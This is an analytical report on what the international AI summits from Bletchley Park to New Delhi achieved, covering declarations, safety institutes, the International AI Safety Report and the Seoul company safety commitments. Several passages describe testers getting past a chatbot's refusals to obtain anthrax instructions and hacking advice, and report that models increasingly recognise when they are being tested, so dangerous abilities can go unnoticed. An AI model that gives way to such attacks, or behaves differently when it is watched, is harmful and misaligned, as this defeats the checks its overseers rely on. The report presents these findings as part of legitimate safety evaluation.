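# What the AI summit series achieved: assessments from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

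## The four summits and whether they put frontier risk on leaders' agendas

At the AI summits, governments, AI companies and researchers from around the world discuss how to handle advanced artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first, which focused on safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. No treaty created the series, and each host has chosen its own name and emphasis.

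| Dates | Host | Official name | Endorsements | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Plan for a network of safety institutes; company safety commitments |
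| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris), with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | 58 countries or 64 signatories, depending on the report | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| 18–19 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | 86 countries and 2 international organisations; 3 more countries joined within days | New Delhi Declaration |

Published counts of the countries endorsing each declaration differ, mostly for minor reasons. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, so the figure of 27 countries in some commentary is wrong. The Seoul summit produced two texts. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives ten countries plus the EU for the leaders' declaration and 27 plus the EU for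 the ministers' statement a day later.

The Paris figure is the least certain. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the day, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories, including the EU and the African Union Commission. In New Delhi's case, 89 countries have signed. Headlines about "88 countries" and then "91 nations" included two international organisations. India's IT minister gave the breakdown in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed afterwards, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

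Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. The Bletchley signatories used nearly this wording but also included narrow systems with dangerous abilities. The frontier shifts as systems improve, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in 2023 that there was no agreed way to decide whether a model qualifies. A summit declaration is a statement that governments endorse at the end of a summit. It has no legal force, so a government that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment.

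Organisers can always cite a declaration as proof of success, so judging a summit also requires asking what participants promised, what they delivered, how much of it would have happened without the summits (attribution), and whether it lasted (durability). Attribution is the hardest to settle, because many governments were already moving on AI in 2023 and nobody can observe what they would have done without Bletchley.

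### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Two months before the Bletchley summit, the UK published five objectives for it. The first was a shared understanding of frontier risks and the need for action, and the second was a process for working on those risks internationally. Both had more to do with getting leaders to pay attention to the risks than with setting rules.

The Bletchley Declaration went further than the usual language about trustworthy AI. Governments acknowledged that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people wanted. They said these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They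 also accepted that the most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, though the declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

The United States and China both endorsed this text, which the UK government (2023) announced as a "world-first agreement".

The Bletchley Declaration obliged no one to do anything, and it contains no deadline, reporting duty or penalty. In it, governments "resolve" to cooperate and to act "as appropriate", and they "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. They set out two areas of work, a shared scientific understanding and national policies based on risk, and note that countries' approaches may differ. Almost the only promise an outsider could later check was to meet again in 2024, which governments did.

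The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists "more ambitious policies", including binding rules, that participants discussed but left for later summits. Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. One suggested that governments presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, with "gates" to pass before release. Others wanted government testing to begin early in training, or official limits on how often a system may fail.

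### The verdicts

The most positive assessments compared Bletchley with what had seemed possible beforehand. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Matthew Gill argued that Prime Minister Sunak had met his aims, "albeit narrow ones". Gill cited an agreement on testing models, a permanent British safety institute, a scientific report with an international advisory panel, and a promise of further summits. He wrote that two weeks earlier, these results would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. He also thought that commercial and technical forces drive AI far more than politics does, and that governments were still catching up.

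Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day at Bletchley, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the alternative was no summit at all, because Britain had not bid against rival hosts. He contrasted the summit with the early internet, whose builders never held such a conversation about security and whose users have suffered the consequences since. He conceded that the declaration was thin on detail and that great powers and rich companies had dominated the event.

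Martin described a polite but fundamental disagreement at Bletchley between people who fear human extinction, optimists such as Meta's delegation, and a middle group, including himself, who see separate and manageable security problems. He wrote that leaders would one day have to decide whether existential risk should be the centre of policy, but that Bletchley was not the time. By his account, frontier risk got onto the agenda in the literal sense that senior people spent two days on it, but they did not agree on how much it mattered.

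Helen Margetts also attended the first day, as one of very few academics (*Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The narrow focus on existential risk had lowered her expectations, but she saw "definite progress" in the testing agreement and the new institutes. She noticed that delegates who agreed on the need for cooperation proposed at least eight different international organisations to lead it.

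The most ambitious causal claims came later, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative written before the Paris summit. It called the first two summits successful for three reasons. First, the series focused on the most capable systems, a niche that broader bodies such as the OECD, the G7 and the UN had left open. Second, the summits were held regularly without any formal structure, and each set tasks to be completed by the next. At Seoul, for instance, companies promised to present their risk management frameworks in Paris. Third, the presence of heads of state pushed governments and firms to act. According to the memo, this gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence and caused "certain countries" to give AI governance a higher political priority.

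This section concerns the last of those claims, but the memo's account of these successes doesn't name the countries or companies. Its authors were well placed to know. Two of the thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind, whose chief executive had been at Bletchley. Another, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the memo counts among the summits' achievements. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo. The memo is therefore decent evidence of how the summits could have had an effect, but weaker evidence of how large that effect was.

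*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reached the opposite conclusion, that the summit had good optics but less substance. It called the declaration a jumble of "commonplace platitudes" that added nothing to the OECD's principles or to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states had adopted. It saw more promise in the second day's deal on testing, if companies cooperated. The criticism is sound with regard to institutions, since the declaration created none. But the commentary quotes only the general pledge to cooperate and omits the paragraph on loss of control and catastrophic harm, which is where anything new would be.

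Other critics objected to the summit's guest list and agenda. More than 100 trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*. They complained that it favoured speculative future risks over existing harms, shut out workers and let big technology firms dominate. Abeba Birhane, then an adviser at the Mozilla Foundation, said talk of extinction had no scientific grounding and was a smokescreen that helped developers evade responsibility. She and the signatories spoke before the summit opened, so they were judging its design rather than its results.

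The organisers had answers to these criticisms. In the chair's summary, the UK government reported that participants wanted present harms tackled with the same energy as frontier risks and did not see the two as mutually exclusive. About 150 people attended, but the hosts had also held discussions beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, and ministers told the UK Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, called it "remarkable" to have assembled so many governments, including China's, in ten weeks. The unions still had no seat, and consultation is a poor substitute for one. But critics who said the summit focused on frontier risk at the expense of present harms were accepting that frontier risk got attention, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that the summit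 was empty optics.

### What had already moved leaders, and what lasted

Much of that attention came before the invitation. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had unsettled governments that planned to regulate AI lightly. By the time delegates reached Bletchley, the G7 had published guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the EU was well into work on its AI Act, the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty, China had its own Global AI Governance Initiative, and the UN had set up an advisory body. The hosts listed all of these in the chair's summary.

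Commentators disagree most clearly about whether the summit influenced President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed days before it began. The Lowy Institute contributor thought Biden had pre-empted Britain, while Martin suggested that a smaller country's deadline had forced the United States to act. Neither offered evidence about how the White House set its timetable, and the dates are consistent with both accounts. Bletchley can most safely be credited with a text on catastrophic risk from frontier AI that the United States and China both endorsed, and with a series of further meetings.

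The coalition at the first summit did not last long. Only ten countries and the EU joined the testing agreement on the second day at Bletchley, and China was not among them. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders' text from the second summit six months later, lists the same eleven parties. At Paris, as the series turned away from safety, China signed the summit statement but the United States did not.

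### Leaders and frontier risk in 2026

Leaders returned to the subject in 2026, mostly in other forums. In June the G7 held a session with AI executives at its summit in Evian, only the second time in 52 years that its leaders had scheduled a formal meeting with company representatives during a summit. John Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), written for the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group just before the session, attributes the meeting to two shocks. One was the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model that exposed how vulnerable governments' computer systems were. The other was an order by President Trump barring the rest of the G7 from the best American models. Kirton does not mention Bletchley, and the worries he describes are cybersecurity, competition with China and child protection, not loss of control.

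It was central in Britain by the autumn. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had proposed in September to broker a global AI agreement through the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing the point where it could improve itself without human direction. He wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four guardrails:

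- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham had already pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. The diagnosis is similar to Bletchley's but more urgent, and independent checking was already under discussion in 2023. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Alex Krasodomski (2026) backed using the G20 this way but said Britain needs the United States and China on board. Both were briefly on board at Bletchley, for a text that placed no obligations on them.

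Four days after Burnham's appearance, King Charles hosted AI companies at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements that grew out of an earlier meeting at his Scottish estate. They call on developers to address "potential existential risks" and to keep humans in control. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia helped develop them. Alex LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the companies signatories, but the principles are not meant as regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Experts asked about the attendance in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) cited the king's convening power and Britain's place outside the US–China contest. One of them mentioned Britain's long record in international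 discussion, but no one quoted in the article credited the Bletchley summit directly.

Burnham's announcement does not credit it either, though this is weak evidence, since a Labour prime minister has little reason to advertise a Conservative predecessor's summit. His choice of the G20 in Manchester is stronger evidence, because the Geneva summit takes place five months earlier. Kirton's explanation also fits a broader argument in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid global progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, what a summit prepares for the next crisis matters more than the attention it attracts at the time.

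The AI Security Institute, which Britain launched around the time of the Bletchley summit as the AI Safety Institute, may be one lasting result of it. The institute briefed Burnham on the risks before he spoke. It warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It will also draft the international standards he wants the G20 to discuss. How much credit the summit deserves for this is debatable, because Sunak had announced the institute a week before the delegates arrived.

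## Safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

In spring 2023, before it had planned a summit, Sunak's government put £100 million into a taskforce meant to build up Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage their use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how the taskforce's purpose changed. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit, and in June he announced one. His government also turned the taskforce towards safety and put it under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned against a reckless race to build more general AI. By the time of the Bletchley summit the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, with a mandate "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity".

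The funding was in place before the summit, but the focus on safety emerged only shortly before it. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to the same Downing Street meeting, which suggests that one set of conversations produced both the institute and the summit. Matthew Gill therefore seems a little generous in counting the institute among Bletchley's results. The summit probably gave the government a deadline and a reason to make a temporary taskforce permanent.

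The Biden administration announced an American institute, within the Commerce Department, alongside the British one. At Seoul, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, in November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's mission statement (2024) cites the Seoul text as its starting point. ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes debut* (2024) lists the network's four priorities as research, testing, guidance and inclusion.

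Membership in the network didn't require a full institute. Some members sent other government offices, and Australia opened its own AI security centre only in 2026. China and India have bodies that The New York Times counts as similar, but neither country is a member.

The network most clearly needed a summit, since it grew directly out of a text that governments signed at one. The spread of institutes owes more to Britain's example. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, visited Australian leaders the year before their centre opened. Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template. She is not a neutral source, but her account describes how one institute could lead to another.

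Much of what the members share is testing methods. After a later meeting in Seoul, they issued a document on good practice in testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Britain also gives away its testing software, Inspect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Common tools matter because two governments that test the same model in different ways can't easily compare their results.

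### Testing models before release

Shortly before Bletchley, Sunak complained that the only people testing frontier models were the companies building them. The testing agreement on the summit's second day was supposed to change that by having governments and developers test models together. The agreement was voluntary, and no British law lets the institute demand a model from a company.

For almost three years the companies mostly cooperated with Britain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but that Britain's AI Security Institute moved as fast as a startup and began large-scale tests as soon as it had access. Anthropic has an interest in good relations with the institute that tests its models, but the institute's resources make his praise plausible. It reports £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical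 staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Its staff attack a model's safeguards and tell the developer what they found. The New York Times watched four of them extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot that had at first refused. They used an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts. The team also got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Other tests measure what a model can do when it complies with requests. In one, models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked through a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the roughly 20 hours a skilled person would need.

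The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release work with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. More encouragingly, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which draws on two years of tests, reports that safeguards are improving. These findings are decent evidence that the testing has made some products safer, because developers can fix a weakness once they know about it. It is harder to tell how often they do, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

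Developers also don't tell the British institute how they trained their top models, and it has no power to delay a release. Testing has become less reliable too. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The institute studies this problem, but a government that sees only the finished model is poorly placed to solve it.

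The high point came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published findings within six days.

Five months later, Anthropic left the institute out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that this was the first time the institute had missed such tests for an Anthropic model. Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September. Although the United States had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before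 UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that an official said the aim was to secure US systems first.

The administration then backed down and let American developers share models early with Britain again, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's models it lasted at least a month, because the company had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story.

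A foreign government obstructed voluntary testing, although the obvious worry had been that a company would refuse. A British law compelling access might not have removed this obstacle. The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. It found that the hacking abilities of two leading open-weight models matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Because of that lag, testing open-weight models can't replace testing frontier models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on privileged access, partly by helping to build a British industry of independent testers.

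### The new names

All three bodies have dropped the word "safety".

| Body | First name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | AI Security Institute (2025) |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (2026) |
| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2025) |

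The name changes can be read as governments retreating from safety, or as technical staff keeping their work going under labels that new political leaders could accept. The trade press noticed the removal of "safety" at once, as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the network's new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the group.

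For Britain, the second reading fits better. Its institute still describes its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and in 2026 it was still studying biological weapons, manipulation and deception by AI systems, as well as hacking. Its funding has grown. However, the institute is very unlikely to have needed the new name to survive a change of government, because Labour had been in power for seven months when it changed the name.

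The survival argument applies better to the network. The United States was still listed as a member in December 2025, almost a year into an administration that disliked the language of AI safety. A blander name may have made it easier to stay, though no official has said so, and remaining listed is a minimal achievement.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes an American institute with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. One director lasted days and the next a few months. The institute has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the institute's findings. Others think a closer connection to the president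 might bring it more money and influence.

Some technical work continues. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale released DualChem, a set of tests for dangerous chemistry knowledge, in October 2026 through a partnership with the centre. The administration has become more interested in testing than its early rhetoric suggested. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that the administration finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

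But outsiders can't judge those tests. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. The United States has therefore kept government testing but given up much of the openness and independence that made a separate institute worth having. Bletchley seems unlikely to have led to the tests, given how closely they followed the breaches.

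### How the International AI Safety Report works

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular review of existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the remedies work. The reviewers don't run their own experiments or make policy recommendations.

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. Yoshua Bengio has chaired all three. For the 2026 edition he led a writing team of more than 30 people, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations.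 The writers consider the comments but have full discretion over the text, and Bengio has final responsibility.

This lets governments give their views but not veto the text. It also means that none of them has formally accepted the findings, since the International AI Safety Report states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. In practice, the report isn't fully independent. Staff of the British institute provide much of the secretariat, the British state owns the copyright, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. However, the senior advisers hold a range of views. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, and Helen Margetts.

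The United States was among the 30 countries that nominated experts for the report's first full edition. It did not back the second edition and is not among the 29 countries named for it, which include China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) mentions this as a sign that the political will to cooperate is fading. The article also argues that scientist-led work can have a "strong depoliticizing effect" and build trust in the evidence between rival powers.

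These two observations are hard to reconcile. If scientific leadership had taken the politics out of AI risk, the country with the most advanced AI companies would have had little reason to leave. The 2026 edition supports the narrower claim that a project run by scientists can continue after a government withdraws. China's nominee stayed, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Princeton helped write the text, and American companies reviewed it. An American refusal would have weakened a negotiated statement more than it did the report.

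Whether governments have used the report is much less clear. In its forewords, Britain's AI minister calls it an essential tool for policymakers, and India's IT minister says it should help them shape national strategies. Neither names a law, budget or decision that followed from an earlier edition. The report's influence is hard to trace because it makes no recommendations, so some could easily have gone unrecorded. Still, the British institute briefed Prime Minister Burnham before he called for a global agreement, which is a more direct link between evidence and a decision than any the report's backers have cited for it.

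It is also hard for an annual review to keep up with advances in AI. According to the report's second edition, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably finish had at least tripled in the previous year, to tasks that take a human about half an hour.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly, which represents far more countries than met at Bletchley, created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report has a narrower scope than the first, partly to avoid duplicating such efforts. It drops subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and concentrates on frontier AI risks. This brings the report closer to the main concern of the Bletchley Declaration, but makes it less useful to governments with other priorities.

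Of all these results, the report most plausibly owes its existence to the summit. No taskforce was already preparing it, and the governments at Bletchley gave it its mandate and were its first audience. The most likely substitute would have come from the UN, but the UN did not create its scientific panel until almost two years after Bletchley. By then, Bengio's team had published an interim version and a full edition.

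## The Seoul company commitments: what was promised and what was done

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Four more signed later. The UK government last added names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out how it would identify and limit severe risks from its models. Outsiders could check this promise more easily than the others.

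### What the companies signed

The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. The companies promised to:

1. Assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close each model comes.
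3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Keep improving these methods, and assign staff and resources to them.
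6. Tell the public how they are carrying all this out, and explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and other outsiders help to judge the risks.

The promise not to develop or deploy is the strongest in the document, and it has no exception for a company whose competitors continue. But the companies kept considerable discretion. Each sets its own thresholds and may withhold information when publishing it would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and in practice each developer decides which of its models count.

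The preamble contains a bigger loophole. It allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve as long as the companies publish their reasons. This covers the strong promise not to deploy, which is in paragraph IV, so the companies kept the right to rewrite it. The commitments also include no outside judge of compliance and no penalty for breaking them.

### Who published a framework

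METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023 and keeps a list of them, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the list included published frameworks from ten of the 16 original signatories and 12 of the 20 signatories overall.

| Signatories | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
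| Later 4 | Magic, Nvidia | none | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance but published no framework for severe risks. Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Counting both would bring the total to 14, but neither document fulfils what the companies agreed to in Seoul.

Little had changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers on evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework. The index doesn't cover the smaller companies that hadn't published one, such as Inflection AI, so one of them may have done so since. Without evidence of that, 12 of 20 remains the best figure for late 2026.

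DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most prominent developers, never signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 they joined 15 other Chinese companies in a separate set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Those commitments include testing before release, but neither company has published a framework of the kind promised in Seoul.

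Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies before Seoul, so the summit can account for at most nine of the 12 frameworks. Some of those nine companies might have published one anyway, to reassure customers or prepare for regulation. Still, the public deadline is a plausible reason why companies such as Naver, G42 and Amazon wrote theirs when they did. This fits the Oxford Martin memo's account of the series, in which each summit set tasks for the next. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy.

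### What the frameworks contain

Some of the published frameworks lack the contents the companies promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks element by element. Nine set capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's framework, for instance, is mostly about harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and has no capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment or development. If all three elements are required, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had put the core of the Seoul text into a published policy by the end of 2025.

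The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the same 12 documents against 65 weighted criteria from a proposed standard that adapts practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company scores 0% on a criterion its framework ignores and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

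Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

These scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, while another could score well on promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests) although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The scores also don't show whether a promised process is any good, since a company can earn marks for defining a threshold even if it sets that threshold far too high.

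The researchers also call their benchmark aspirational and caution that AI risk management is young, so low scores may be natural compared with industries that have decades of practice. Many of the Seoul promises were much looser than SaferAI's criteria, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company broke 82% of its promises. For example, eight of the 12 companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer, which the Seoul text never asked for.

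But youth explains only part of the result. The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where the median company scores 20% and a company that combined the best existing commitments would score 75%. Committees, audits and clear lines of responsibility are old ideas that companies can borrow from other industries. SaferAI's own advice, however, helped raise the 75% figure, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that earned the top marks for its risk committee and external audits.

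The scores are most useful where the criteria overlap with the Seoul text. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Yet the Seoul text specifies that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold.

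### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted largely of if-then rules. For instance, if a model became capable enough to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it couldn't do so in time.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the safeguards the company will maintain whatever others do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or if all its close competitors can make such a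 case and it has to catch up with them. It has no obligation to stop if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would feel most pressure to continue.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The company also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no single company could build some safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers. An executive told TIME, as relayed by Semafor, that unilateral commitments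 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They point out that the promise had always been weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor, and the 2024 version widened this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also think the old policy created a perverse incentive, since a company that must pause at a threshold has a reason not to notice that it has reached one. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. They mainly worry that other companies will copy the retreat without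 the added openness.

Others were harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, a clarification it first made in April. This is a statement of intent that Anthropic can easily revise, and METR lists five versions of the policy from 2026 alone.

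Version 3.0 is a clear retreat from the wording of paragraph IV, which Anthropic signed in Seoul. It's harder to call it a breach, because the preamble requires only that a company publish its reasons for changing its approach, and Anthropic did. The collective action argument damages the Seoul commitments more than the retreat itself does. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the same promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. If those promises had been reliable, Anthropic would have had less reason to fear being the only company to stop.

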